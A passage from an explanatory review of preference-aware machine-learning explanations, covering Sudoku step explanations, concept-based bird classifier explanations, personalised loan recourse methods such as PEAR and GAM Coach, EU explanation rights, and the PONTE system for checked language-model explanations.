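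They found no such bias in an adaptive method that asks people only to choose. This is mildly reassuring for MACHOP, which also asks for choices but selects its questions differently. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* argues that analysts can ignore how the questions were chosen if they base their estimates on the likelihood (the probability of the observed answers under each possible set of weights). That argument does not apply to MACHOP's update, which never calculates a likelihood. A simple check would be to train MACHOP twice with the same person, starting from different puzzles, and see whether the two sets of weights lead to the same explanations.

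### Learning to read the explanations

Even this check would be hard to interpret if the person had changed in the meantime. Foschini and colleagues assume that one set of weights describes a user across all puzzles and throughout the session. But after reading 200 explanations, a beginner may be able to follow an argument about three constraints that was baffling at first. People can also form preferences by answering the questions.

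*Constructive Preference Elicitation* warns that people discover or refine their criteria while they look at options. It describes a variant that occasionally asks users why they prefer one option and adds any new criterion to the formula. In one simulation, this variant started with two of the user's 50 criteria and found the best option after learning roughly 60 per cent of them. Asked the same question, a Sudoku player could mention something the 12 features leave out, such as how far apart the relevant cells are.

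The study also did not test whether participants understood the explanations they chose. They may have picked the one that was easier to follow, or the one that looked tidier or more familiar. This would be easy to test with Sudoku. Researchers could highlight the facts and constraints, hide the new digit and measure how quickly and accurately people work it out. They could also include some invalid steps and count how many people notice.

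## Image classifiers: which concepts to mention, and how many

An image classifier is a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird. Its output does not follow from a few known rules, as a Sudoku digit does, so it has to be explained in other terms. Concept-based explanations use things that people can see in the picture. If a classifier labels a photograph "American goldfinch", the explanation might mention the bird's yellow belly and black forehead. CUB, a widely used collection of bird photographs, has 312 such concepts, and about 30 apply to an average picture, so a designer has to decide which ones to show and how many.

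### A score for each species

Many concept-based explanations are weighted sums that give each class a score. The class with the highest score should match the classifier's output. Suppose the explanations for two yellow birds are:

American goldfinch = 2.0 × yellow belly + 1.5 × black forehead − 1.0 × dark crown

Wilson's warbler = 2.2 × yellow belly − 1.2 × black forehead + 1.8 × dark crown

Each concept counts as 1 if it appears in the photograph and 0 if not. Our photograph shows a yellow belly and a black forehead, so the goldfinch scores 3.5 and the warbler 1.0. Someone who overlooks the forehead gets 2.0 for the goldfinch and 2.2 for the warbler, and wrongly concludes that the classifier's output was "Wilson's warbler".

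Software finds the weights by fitting the sums to the classifier's outputs on a separate set of pictures with labelled concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that the result depends heavily on this set. For the same classifier, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one set, but plaything and road with another.

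The researchers also trained simple models to recognise the concepts in CUB. The median precision score was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species. If a simple model recognises goldfinches much better than black foreheads, the classifier may not be using the forehead to identify a goldfinch.

### Eight, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 crowd workers and used pictures of places, such as homes and shops, instead of birds. Three groups ticked every listed concept they could see in a picture, while the screen updated the scores of four possible classes. They then guessed the classifier's output. A fourth group had no concepts and saw ten example pictures for each class. The researchers used only pictures where ticking the correct concepts would give the classifier's output the highest score.

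| Explanation | People | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 25 | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often people's ticks gave the right class the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

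People recognised a smaller share of the concepts when the list was longer. This may be partly because they hurried, since the time per concept fell from 2.2 to 1.4 seconds. Longer lists also have to include less obvious things, such as "ashcan" and "pedestal" in one list of 32. But the number of concepts made almost no difference to how well people predicted the classifier's output. The advantage of concept lists over example pictures was also too small to be convincing. The eight-concept group led by 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 8 points if the published standard deviations describe differences between participants.

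Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they would prefer up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. A bar chart showed that explanations with more concepts matched the classifier's output more often. Sixteen was the most popular choice, with 33 per cent, followed by 8 with 28 per cent and 32 with 21 per cent. Only 6 per cent chose 64, which leaves about 12 per cent for 4.

The paper's abstract describes this as an upper bound of 32 concepts, beyond which explanations are "much less practically useful". The study does not establish that bound, because nobody used more than 32 concepts in the task and so the researchers could not observe a drop in usefulness beyond it. In the preference question, anyone who wanted 40 had to choose between 32 and 64. Most people asked for fewer than 32, with about 73 per cent choosing 16 or fewer.

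The answers also depended on the bar chart. One participant chose 16 because more concepts seemed to add little correctness. If the chart had shown a large improvement between 16 and 64, they might have chosen 64. The improvement varies between methods. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) found that some methods became only slightly more faithful, or even less faithful, as they used more concepts.

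### Choosing concepts for a listener

A short list of concepts can still be useless if the concepts apply to many classes. "Black eye", for example, is true of a goldfinch but also of many other birds. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore select concepts by what someone can infer from them. One model, the "speaker", receives the classifier's internal representation of a picture and produces a few claims about the picture. Another, the "listener", receives only these claims and predicts the classifier's output.

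This approach builds on the rational speech act framework, a mathematical account of how people choose and interpret words. It consists of three equations, in which w is a state of the world (here, the species) and u is an utterance:

Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ δ(u, w) × P₀(w)

Pragmatic speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u) × P₁(u)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P₁(w)

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The value of δ is 1 if the utterance is true of the species and 0 if it is false. P₀(w) and P₁(w) are the probabilities of each species before anyone speaks. P₁(u) is the speaker's initial inclination towards each utterance, which could favour ones that are short or free of jargon.

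Suppose the bird is equally likely to be a goldfinch, a Wilson's warbler or a scarlet tanager, and the speaker can make only one claim. All three birds have a black eye, the goldfinch and the warbler have a yellow belly, and only the goldfinch has a black forehead. The speaker has no initial preference among the claims.

| Claim | Literal listener's probability of "goldfinch" | Speaker's probability of making the claim about a goldfinch | Speaker's probability of making the claim about a Wilson's warbler |
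|---|---|---|---|
| Black eye | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Yellow belly | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Black forehead | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0 |

The speaker is most likely to describe the goldfinch by its forehead. A pragmatic listener can also learn from what the speaker leaves out. Theropability that the speaker says "yellow belly" is 0.27 for the goldfinch and 0.60 for the other yellow bird. After hearing "yellow belly", this listener therefore gives the goldfinch a probability of 31 per cent, because a speaker describing a goldfinch would probably have mentioned the forehead. A literal listener would consider the two yellow birds equally likely.

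### Learning from pairs

The training objective combines truth with usefulness to the listener. Training looks for the speaker and listener that maximise the average of:

log P(u | x) + α × log P_L(ŷ | u)

Here x is the picture and ŷ is the classifier's output. The first term is higher for explanations that are true of the picture, and the second is higher for those that let the listener infer the output. The weight α was 0.2 in the main experiments.

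Teneggi and colleagues calculate an explanation's truth score by adding up its correct claims and dividing by its total number of claims. A correct claim that something is absent counts for 0.4, because most of the 312 descriptions are false for any given bird. They rank explanations by this score plus α times the listener's probability of the right output. The table applies the formula to three invented explanations of the goldfinch picture, each with six claims.

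| Explanation | Truth | Listener's probability of "goldfinch" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six true but vague claims | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| Five true claims, including "black forehead", and a correct "not red" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Five true claims and a false one that makes the species obvious | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

The explanation with the black forehead ranks first. The explanation with a false claim also ranks above the vague one, so a false claim can raise an explanation's rank if it helps the listener. (The printed ranking formula omits the logarithm from the listener's term, but restoring it would not change the order here.) If α were set to zero, which makes the speaker "literal", the vague explanation would rank first. In the experiments, the pragmatic speaker's claims were less accurate than the literal speaker's for chest X-rays, but there was little difference for birds.

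The speaker learns from pairs of explanations. For each picture it produces four candidates, and ranking them gives six pairs. The probability of preferring one explanation to another follows the same logit formula as in the choice experiments on loans. But instead of estimating utilities, the method adjusts the speaker directly, using a technique called direct preference optimisation. It minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

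loss = −log σ(β × log[S(u⁺) ÷ S_ref(u⁺)] − β × log[S(u⁻) ÷ S_ref(u⁻)])

S(u⁺) and S(u⁻) are the probabilities that the speaker produces the preferred and the rejected explanation, and S_ref gives the corresponding probabilities for the previous version of the speaker. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β was 0.6. Before an update, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the update doubles the probability of the preferred explanation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.36. The listener then trains on the new explanations, and the cycle repeats.

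The speaker needs only pairs, so real users could supply them without anyone modeling how they think. These experiments simulated all the preferences. For chest X-rays, one simulated listener was a "doctor" who preferred clinical terms, and another was a "patient" who preferred everyday ones. Listeners became less certain about the classifier's output the further an explanation was from their preferred terms, so a disliked explanation was harder to understand by definition. The simulation therefore rules out a patient who likes the everyday wording better but learns less from it, as a real patient might.

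### Results on three datasets

Teneggi and colleagues tested the method on birds (CUB), everyday objects (ImageNet) and chest X-rays (CheXpert). The last three columns show how often a listener model recovered the classifier's output, whether or not that output was correct. V-IP is an earlier method that builds an explanation by adding the most informative claim at each step.

| Dataset | Classes | Claims per explanation | V-IP | Literal | Pragmatic |
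|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 6 | 26.2% | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet | 300 | 12 | 51.1% | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| CheXpert | 2 | 4 | – | 84.6% | 98.7% |

The pragmatic speaker did best on all three, but its lead over V-IP depends on the length of the explanation. On ImageNet, V-IP did better with more than 40 claims. On CUB, it did so after six claims according to the main text, or 12 according to the appendix.

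A listener can recover the classifier's output without learning how the classifier produced it. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that the truth score compares the claims only with the picture, so the speaker could mention the black forehead even if the classifier ignored it. They suggest using only concepts that have a statistically significant effect on the classifier's output, but leave this for future work.

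### Forty people and five birds

The user study measured whether people could infer the right species from an explanation, not whether they liked the explanation. Forty people learned to recognise five species, which the researchers called Bird A to Bird E so that the names would give no clues. They then identified 20 birds from lists of claims, without seeing the pictures. Some lists came from a "topic" speaker, a pragmatic speaker trained for a listener who prefers claims about the head, colours and patterns.

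Overall, people did best with the topic speaker, but the results for individual species were less consistent. The table shows the published accuracy for three species. Each figure is based on about 32 answers, and guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Species | Literal | V-IP | Pragmatic | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 6% | – | 52% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | 44% | – | 60% | 36% |
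| Black-and-white warbler | – | 80% | 71% | 94% |

The literal speaker described the goldfinch accurately, but the only colour it mentioned was the bird's eye colour. The pragmatic speaker described the bird as yellow, which also fits Wilson's warbler. Only the topic speaker mentioned the black wings and black forehead.

The topic speaker's list for Wilson's warbler had six concepts: yellow throat, yellow breast, yellow belly, yellow underparts, and "solid" (unpatterned) breast and belly. Together they give little more information than "yellow bird". The list omitted the dark crown, the species' most distinctive trait, even though the preferred topics included the head. The number of concepts is therefore a poor measure of how informative an explanation is.

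With the topic speaker, the listener model identified Wilson's warbler 96 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people. This may be because the speaker and listener train together and can develop a private code. The pragmatic speaker tends to give similar lists for all pictures of a species, so the listener can learn that a particular combination of yellow parts means "Wilson's warbler", whereas a person who has not learned the code can tell only that the bird is yellow.

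The researchers made their own assumption about which topics people would prefer. They left out the bill, tail and shape because most people might find them hard to distinguish, but claims about the bill seem to have helped people identify Wilson's warbler. Teneggi and colleagues conclude that collecting people's preferences is important. Researchers would still have to choose whether to ask people which list they like better or which one makes the species easier to identify.

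### How 32 became a standard

Later papers turned the preference for 32 or fewer concepts into a design rule. *UFO* (2023), which presents a method for making concept explanations understandable, treats this stated preference as a limit on ability. It cites Ramaswamy and colleagues as showing that people "can realistically only reason with a small number" of concepts, typically 16 or 32, and fixes the number at 16 in its main experiments.

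In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues used the limit to justify a measure of explanation length. Their software looks for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve or change a classifier's output. For example, "yellow belly" and "black forehead" form such a set if the classifier still outputs "goldfinch" after the software erases everything else from the classifier's internal representation, and neither concept is enough alone. The length measure shows how much of the explanation comes from sets of up to a given size.

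The paper cites a "strict upper bound of 32" concepts and reports that most of its explanations have eight or fewer, a range it describes as optimal for human accuracy. But eight was the shortest list that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, so their study cannot show that it is the best length. People also predicted the output only 1.2 percentage points more accurately with eight concepts than with 32. The paper's explanations are short partly because one of its three search methods stopped at two concepts.

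The limit probably does not apply to this task. In the original study, people checked one list of concepts against a picture. Canizales and colleagues describe a group of pictures with several sets of concepts, and needed up to ten sets to cover every picture in most groups. Ten sets of eight could contain 80 concepts. Short sets can also be baffling. One of the most widely applicable explanations for satellite pictures of farmland was the single concept "fairy".

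Other papers count concepts differently, which makes a common limit hard to apply. *VLG-CBM* (2024) counts the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class, whereas *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) counts how many are needed to explain each prediction. One of the second paper's bird models uses 271 concepts in total but needs only about five to explain an average prediction. Whether it meets a limit of 32 depends on which number matters to the user. *ConSim* (2025) tested vocabularies of 3 to 500 concepts, and the best size was often very large because the explanations showed only the most important concepts.

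The purpose of the explanation also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected their results on recognising concepts to hold at any level of expertise, but not necessarily their results on preferences. They suggested that developers looking for faults in a model might accept more concepts for greater correctness. Canizales and colleagues designed their explanations for analysts who look for such faults, a group that Ramaswamy and colleagues thought might not share the preference they had found.

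## Refused loans: asking what the applicant can change

People like counterfactuals relatively well after a refused loan, but a counterfactual helps them only if they can make the change it describes. Paying off a credit card may take one applicant five minutes and be impossible for another with the same credit record. The lender's data do not show this difference, so the lender has to ask applicants what they can change.

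### One refusal, two applicants

Algorithmic recourse is advice on which actions would overturn an unfavourable automated decision. A recourse plan consists of one or more such actions. Many plans may work, so the software needs a cost function, a formula for how much effort each plan would take. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, define the task as follows:

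find the plan I with the lowest cost C(I | w), provided that h(I(s)) ≠ h(s)

Here s is the applicant's current data, I(s) is the data after the plan, and h is the model's decision. The weights w describe how hard each change is for this person.

Ana's application scored 64 points, and the lender refuses anyone with 50 or more. Suppose that Ben has exactly the same record: two missed payments in the past year, 80 per cent of his card limit in use and a request for £10,000. Three plans would bring either score down to 49:

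- **Card:** reduce card use to 30 per cent.
- **Wait:** apply again in five months, when one of the missed payments will be more than a year old.
- **Mix:** reduce card use to 50 per cent and ask for only £4,000.

Ana has savings that could pay off the card, but she needs a car now to get to work. Ben has high medical bills and no savings, but he wants the loan for a kitchen that can wait. Their costs might look like this:

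| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tenth less of the card limit | 1 | 6 |
| Waiting a month | 4 | 1 |
| Borrowing £1,000 less | 3 | 1 |
| **Total for Card** | 5 | 30 |
| **Total for Wait** | 20 | 5 |
| **Total for Mix** | 21 | 24 |

Ana's best plan is to pay off her card, and Ben's is to wait. Software that picks the plan with the fewest changes would rank the two plans equally, because each involves one change. If the lender sent Ben the Card plan, his regret (the extra cost compared with his best plan) would be 25.

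The cost function used by De Toni and colleagues can also include links between changes:

cost of changing feature k = wₖ × size of the change + the sum of wⱼₖ × sⱼ over all related features j

The second part makes the cost depend on the person's current situation. For example, a manager may find it easier to get a raise than a junior employee does. It can also make the order of the actions matter, because getting a degree first can make it easier to get a better job.

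### Learning costs from choices

De Toni and colleagues developed PEAR, a method that estimates these costs from choices between plans, so that applicants need not state them as numbers:

1. The software starts with a probability for each possible set of weights, based for instance on what is known about other applicants.
2. It shows the applicant two to four plans that would all overturn the decision, and the applicant picks one.
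3. It raises the probability of weights that make this choice likely and lowers the probability of the others.
4. It imagines that the applicant has completed the first action in the chosen plan, and asks the next question from that new situation.
5. After a fixed number of questions, it averages the weights and searches for the cheapest plan.

For the third step, the version that allows for mistakes uses a logit formula, as the choice experiments did:

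P(choosing a plan) = e^(−λ × its cost) ÷ the sum of e^(−λ × cost) over all the plans shown

The number λ controls how reliably people choose the cheaper plan. Take λ = 0.1 and a third applicant, Carla, who has the same record. The software considers it equally likely that her costs are like Ana's or like Ben's. It offers her Card and Wait, and she picks Wait. Someone like Ana would do this with a probability of 0.18, and someone like Ben with a probability of 0.92. Bayes' rule then gives:

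P(Carla is like Ben) = 0.5 × 0.92 ÷ (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.84

A single answer has moved the probability from 50 to 84 per cent, while still allowing for a wrong click.

To choose a question, PEAR uses a measure called the expected utility of selection. For each set of plans it could show, it works out how much the applicant's favourite in that set would cost on average, given everything that is still uncertain. Before Carla's first answer, the averages are:

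- Card and Wait: (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5
- Card and Mix: (5 + 24) ÷ 2 = 14.5
- Wait and Mix: (20 + 5) ÷ 2 = 12.5

The software asks about Card and Wait because this pair has the lowest average. The pair includes a good plan for each kind of person Carla might be, so her choice also helps show which kind she is. With many plans, comparing every possible set would take too long, so PEAR builds the set one plan at a time. While doing so, it assumes that people always choose the plan that is easiest for them. It also chooses each question without planning for later ones.

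The average in the last step can hide a lot of uncertainty. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes another method that learns how hard different changes would be for an applicant before recommending a plan, but this one considers all the estimates that remain plausible.

### Ten questions to simulated applicants

De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR with simulated users on an income dataset and a credit dataset. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the plan is as good as one based on the user's true costs, and 1 means it is no better than a plan based on average costs. After ten questions, regret was between 0.09 and 0.45. It was lowest when users chose from four plans without making mistakes, and highest when they chose from two and sometimes made mistakes.

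The paper's conclusion that the plans are "at least 50% cheaper" than those that ignore preferences does not follow from this. If a user's best plan costs 100 and the plan based on average costs would cost that user 120, a regret of 0.45 means a cost of 109, which is only 9 per cent less than 120.

In direct comparisons on the credit data, PEAR found a plan for 89 per cent of users, at an average cost of 100. A method that looks for short plans found one for 86 per cent, at a cost of 162. The closest competitor matched PEAR's cost but found plans for only 57 per cent. Among the users with the lowest scores from the credit model, PEAR found a plan for just 58 per cent. Better questions about preferences may do little for the other 42 per cent, who first need a plan that would get the loan approved.

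The researchers specified by hand which changes affect the cost of others. When they removed all these links from the software's version, the average cost rose by 18 per cent in the income data and 6 per cent in the credit data. A lender could therefore make some mistakes about the links without ruining the advice. But the simulated users followed the same kind of formula that the software fitted to their answers, so the results have the same weakness as the simulated rankings of rules. De Toni and colleagues explain that a test with real people is difficult because participants would have to feel that a machine had treated them unfairly in something important to their lives.

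### What participants did with a guided interface

Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, took a first step with a pilot study of a fictional loan. Their guided interface shows one plan at a time and asks the user to:

- rate the plan, from "Terrible" to "Great";
- say how achievable each change in it is, from "Very difficult" to "Very easy";
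- optionally set an acceptable range or a list of acceptable options;
- accept the plan or request a new one.

These questions differ from PEAR's. The researchers describe an algorithm inspired by PEAR that learns from choices between plans, but their interface collects ratings. They do not explain how the software converts the ratings into costs. Asking how difficult a change would be is also close to asking for the weights directly, although five verbal options are easier to handle than numbers.

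For comparison, the researchers built an exploratory interface. It could show several plans at once and let users set limits on any feature they could change, but it did not learn from their answers. Twelve people, recruited through a call to university students, used both interfaces in random order. They played a different fictional applicant each time, rated each interface on six qualities and explained their ratings.

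None of the differences in ratings were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 12 participants. In the comments, one participant preferred the guided version because the other "took too much time and confused me". Another found the exploratory version harder but preferred it because it gave her more options to change. A third was more excited by the exploratory version but thought the guided one might be more interesting to someone who really wanted a loan.

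Participants praised the freedom to change the inputs, but Esfahani and colleagues note that participants never made elaborate use of it. Their stated preference for control was therefore stronger than their behaviour suggested. The role-play also makes their answers about difficulty hard to interpret, because a student deciding how easily a fictional person could change jobs has no experience of that person's life and must invent an answer.

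### Letting applicants set the limits

The exploratory interface imitated *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023), a tool designed for generalised additive models. These models add up a score for each input and for some pairs of inputs. GAM Coach begins with five plans. Users can then set how difficult each change is, the range they would accept, and the maximum number of features a plan may change. They can also move a slider to see how a different value would affect the decision.

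A difficulty setting of "very easy" multiplies the cost of a change by 0.1, "neutral" by 1 and "very hard" by 10, while "impossible" excludes the change. The software then searches for plans that stay within all the limits and have the lowest total cost. Ben can mark card use as "very hard", so the software does not have to infer his situation from his choices, as PEAR does. However, he has to work out which settings matter.

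In one study, 41 crowd workers imagined they had been refused a loan, and they disagreed sharply about what would be easy to change. Participants had marked the loan amount as "very easy" to change in six of the plans they chose, and as "impossible" in nine. No single estimate of how hard each change is could suit both groups. The chosen plans had about two changes on average, and participants typically said they chose them because the changes were realistic, small or good for them anyway.

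Of the 41 participants, 33 chose plans that reflected their own settings and eight chose one of the five initial plans. Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer personalised plans. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a typical participant saw ten personalised plans and only five initial ones. If participants had picked at random from these 15, about 27 of the 41 would have chosen a personalised plan. Participants had also watched a tutorial on the tool, and the study had no control group and no comparison with plans based on someone else's settings.

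In the logs, participants often changed their first answers. Among those who set a difficulty, 28 per cent immediately changed it for the same feature, mostly to a more extreme level. Among those who set an acceptable range, 88 per cent immediately changed it, though some may just have been adjusting a slider. Wang and colleagues think people needed a few attempts to learn how the settings work. A form that allowed only one answer to each question would have recorded the earlier answers.

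Participants explored for an average of 8 minutes and 38 seconds before finding a satisfactory plan. Exploration also exposed odd behaviour in the model, which seven people reported. One plan recommended borrowing $13 more, which was confusing for the applicant but useful for anyone looking for faults in the model.

### Five general preferences

A shorter approach is to ask what kind of plan someone wants. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *T-COL*, offer five general preferences and translate each into a property of the counterfactual:

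| What the user wants | What the software looks for |
|---|---|
| To focus on a few things | Few changed features |
| Something easier to do | A small total change |
| The highest chance of success | A result that should survive a change of model |
| Similar successful cases | Closeness to a similar accepted case |
| What most successful cases have in common | Closeness to the centre of the accepted cases |

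The software picks an accepted case that suits the preference and combines some of that case's values with the applicant's. To save time, it splits the features into small groups, tries every combination within each group and joins the best ones.

Answering one question takes far less effort than answering ten, but it cannot distinguish Ana from Ben. If both ask for something "easier to do", they get the same advice because their records are identical. The researchers acknowledge that they treated distance in the data as difficulty, and that this does not reflect how hard a change is in real life.

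The translation also did not always produce the intended result. In four of the five datasets, the setting for people who want to focus on a few things changed a larger share of the features than any of the other four settings.

To test the method, the researchers used AI models to simulate almost 24,000 users, selected because their questionnaire answers were much like real people's. These simulated users usually chose T-COL's explanations over those of older methods. But the researchers had told each one which preference to follow and shown it scores for properties such as distance. A model told to favor easy plans can pick the one with the smaller distance, so its choice reveals little about what refused applicants would find easy.

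### Wrong answers and revealing ones

Applicants can misjudge what they are able to change. One participant in the GAM Coach study was still unsure what credit utilisation (card use) meant after reading the tool's definition, so they could hardly have judged how hard it would be to reduce. Other applicants may overestimate how fast they can repay a debt.

Marking a change "impossible" unnecessarily is particularly harmful because it removes every plan that includes the change. If Ana excludes changes to her card use, her missed payments and card use still add up to 54 points, so reducing the loan cannot help and she has to wait. A designer could limit the harm by showing what each restriction rules out, for example, "You could apply now if you reduced your card use to 30 per cent." This would let Ana reconsider without overruling her. A single mistake does less harm in PEAR, but PEAR would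 not correct someone who is consistently wrong about their own abilities.

A lender could also use the answers against the applicant. If Ana marks a five-month wait as "very hard", the lender learns that she needs money urgently and might offer her a more expensive loan. Ben's answer that he can't cut his spending could reveal his illness. De Toni and colleagues warn that elicitation may involve sensitive questions, that malicious parties could manipulate the process, and that lenders may need legal advice on handling the data. They also note that the starting probabilities may describe minority groups poorly, so the software would need to ask people in those groups more questions to learn how hard each change is for them.

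One safeguard is to keep the answers away from the lender. GAM Coach runs entirely in the user's browser, so the difficulty settings need not leave the applicant's computer. The drawback for the lender is that its model has to run there too, which gives applicants a copy.

GAM Coach also proposes a digitally signed receipt that commits the lender to approving the loan if the applicant completes the plan. A real lender would have to sign these receipts on its own computers, because it could not put its secret signing key in every applicant's browser. It would then see the applicant's saved plans, though it would still not need the difficulty settings.

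### What EU law requires

The format an applicant prefers does not affect their EU right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment. This right comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people subject to certain automated decisions request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to learn which procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's personal data to reach the result. The company must explain this concisely and intelligibly, and handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

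This duty differs from giving good advice. If Ben rules out changing his card use, the best plan for him is to wait, and a message tailored to his limits might not mention the card. But card use contributed 24 of his 64 points, and he needs to know this to check whether the figure is correct. So a lender should let his preferences determine the advice, but not which parts of the decision it discloses.

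The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right. *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on people, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, notes that the high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The list excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right could cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a model's score. However, the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

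It is now less clear when this right takes effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and the main rules on high-risk systems in areas such as credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, changed the timetable, citing delays in preparing technical standards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. For credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

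The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. The law firm Steptoe also notes that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their existing dates. On this reading, the Article 86 right has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. The GDPR right does not depend on this classification, so applicants refused by a fully automated system can already rely on it.

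## Explanations written by language models: revising after feedback

GAM Coach lets applicants change the advice they receive, but not its wording. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can rewrite an explanation as often as a user asks, with fewer numbers or more advice. It can also get the facts wrong or change them to suit the reader.

Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, describe a system in which another model makes the decision, standard explanation methods produce the facts, and the language model only turns these facts into prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a language model to explain its own prediction may influence how it makes the prediction. PONTE has the advantage that the decision is made before the language model starts writing.

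### Four preferences and three checks

PONTE describes a user's preferences with four numbers between 0 and 1.

| Preference | Near 0 | Near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Technicality | Plain language | Specialist terms and exact figures |
| Verbosity | Terse, loosely connected statements | Long, continuous prose |
| Depth | One factor at a time | How several factors interact |
| Actionability | An account of the current decision | Concrete steps towards a different one |

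A new user starts with the profile of a typical patient, clinician, loan applicant or bank officer. After reading an explanation, the user comments on it in ordinary language. A language model translates the comment into a change between −1 and 1 for each preference, and the software updates the profile:

new value = old value + 0.2 × change

The software limits results to the range from 0 to 1. Once the user is satisfied, it keeps the profile for later explanations. Users can say in a comment what should change, which is more direct than inferring it from their choice between two Sudoku explanations. But translating a comment into profile changes can go wrong, because "too complicated" could refer to the vocabulary, the length or the depth.

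Each version has to pass three checks before the user sees it:

- **Numbers:** the language model puts tags around the figures in its text, and ordinary code compares them with the facts. The tolerance is 0.05.
- **Completeness:** the text must mention every input that the counterfactual changes.
- **Style:** a language model scores the text on the four preferences, and the result may differ from the user's profile by at most 0.2.

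If a version fails, the language model receives a description of the fault and tries again, up to ten times. An optional component looks up medical or financial literature to support general claims, such as why a high blood sugar level is a risk.

### Two rounds of feedback

Suppose Ana's lender uses PONTE with the counterfactual about her card use. She first reads:

"Your application scored 64 points, and we refuse applications with 50 or more. Your two missed payments added 30 points, your card use of 80 per cent added 24 and the size of the loan added 10. With card use of 30 per cent, you would have scored 49."

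She replies, "Too many figures. What should I do?" The software translates this as −1 for technicality, −0.5 for verbosity and +1 for actionability. The language model then drafts a version that tells her to reduce her card use to 40 per cent. The number check rejects this draft, fortunately for Ana, who would still have scored 52. The corrected version reads:

"To get this loan, pay off part of your credit card, so that you use 30 per cent of the limit instead of 80."

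Ana then asks, "Why is it all about my card?" This becomes +1 for depth and +0.5 for verbosity, and the third version reads:

"Your missed payments, your card use and the size of the loan together took you over our limit. The missed payments counted most, but you cannot undo them. Reducing your card use from 80 to 30 per cent of your credit limit would be enough to get the loan."

| Preference | Start | After the first comment | After the second comment |
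|---|---|---|---|
| Technicality | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Verbosity | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Depth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Actionability | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The second version left out the missed payments, which contributed most to Ana's score. It passed the completeness check because the counterfactual changes only her card use. If Ana had stopped at that version, she would have had no reason to check the missed payments for a clerical error.

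Suppose she had replied instead, "I think you refused me because I asked for too much." None of the four preferences can represent this belief. The language model that writes the next version works from the facts and the four numbers, so it has little opportunity to agree with her. But the system would also lose a comment such as "I missed only one payment", which a lender should pass to someone who can check the record.

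### Results with and without the checks

Vineis and colleagues tested PONTE on predictions of diabetes and loan default, using two language models. The table compares the full system with a single unchecked attempt. Each row is based on 100 explanations.

| Task and language model | Numbers correct | Complete | Style matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi-k2.5 | 99% → 100% | 80% → 99% | 96% → 99% |
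| Diabetes, GPT-OSS-20b | 97% → 100% | 95% → 97% | 39% → 94% |
| Loans, Kimi-k2.5 | 99% → 100% | 88% → 98% | 97% → 99% |
| Loans, GPT-OSS-20b | 96% → 100% | 91% → 98% | 86% → 99% |

Successful explanations took an average of 1.1 to 1.8 steps, and between 1 and 5 per cent of explanations still failed after ten attempts. The language models rarely got a number wrong even without checks, so the main gains were in completeness and style. Software that rejects texts until they pass a test will do better on that test, so the results show that passing takes few steps, but not that readers were better informed.

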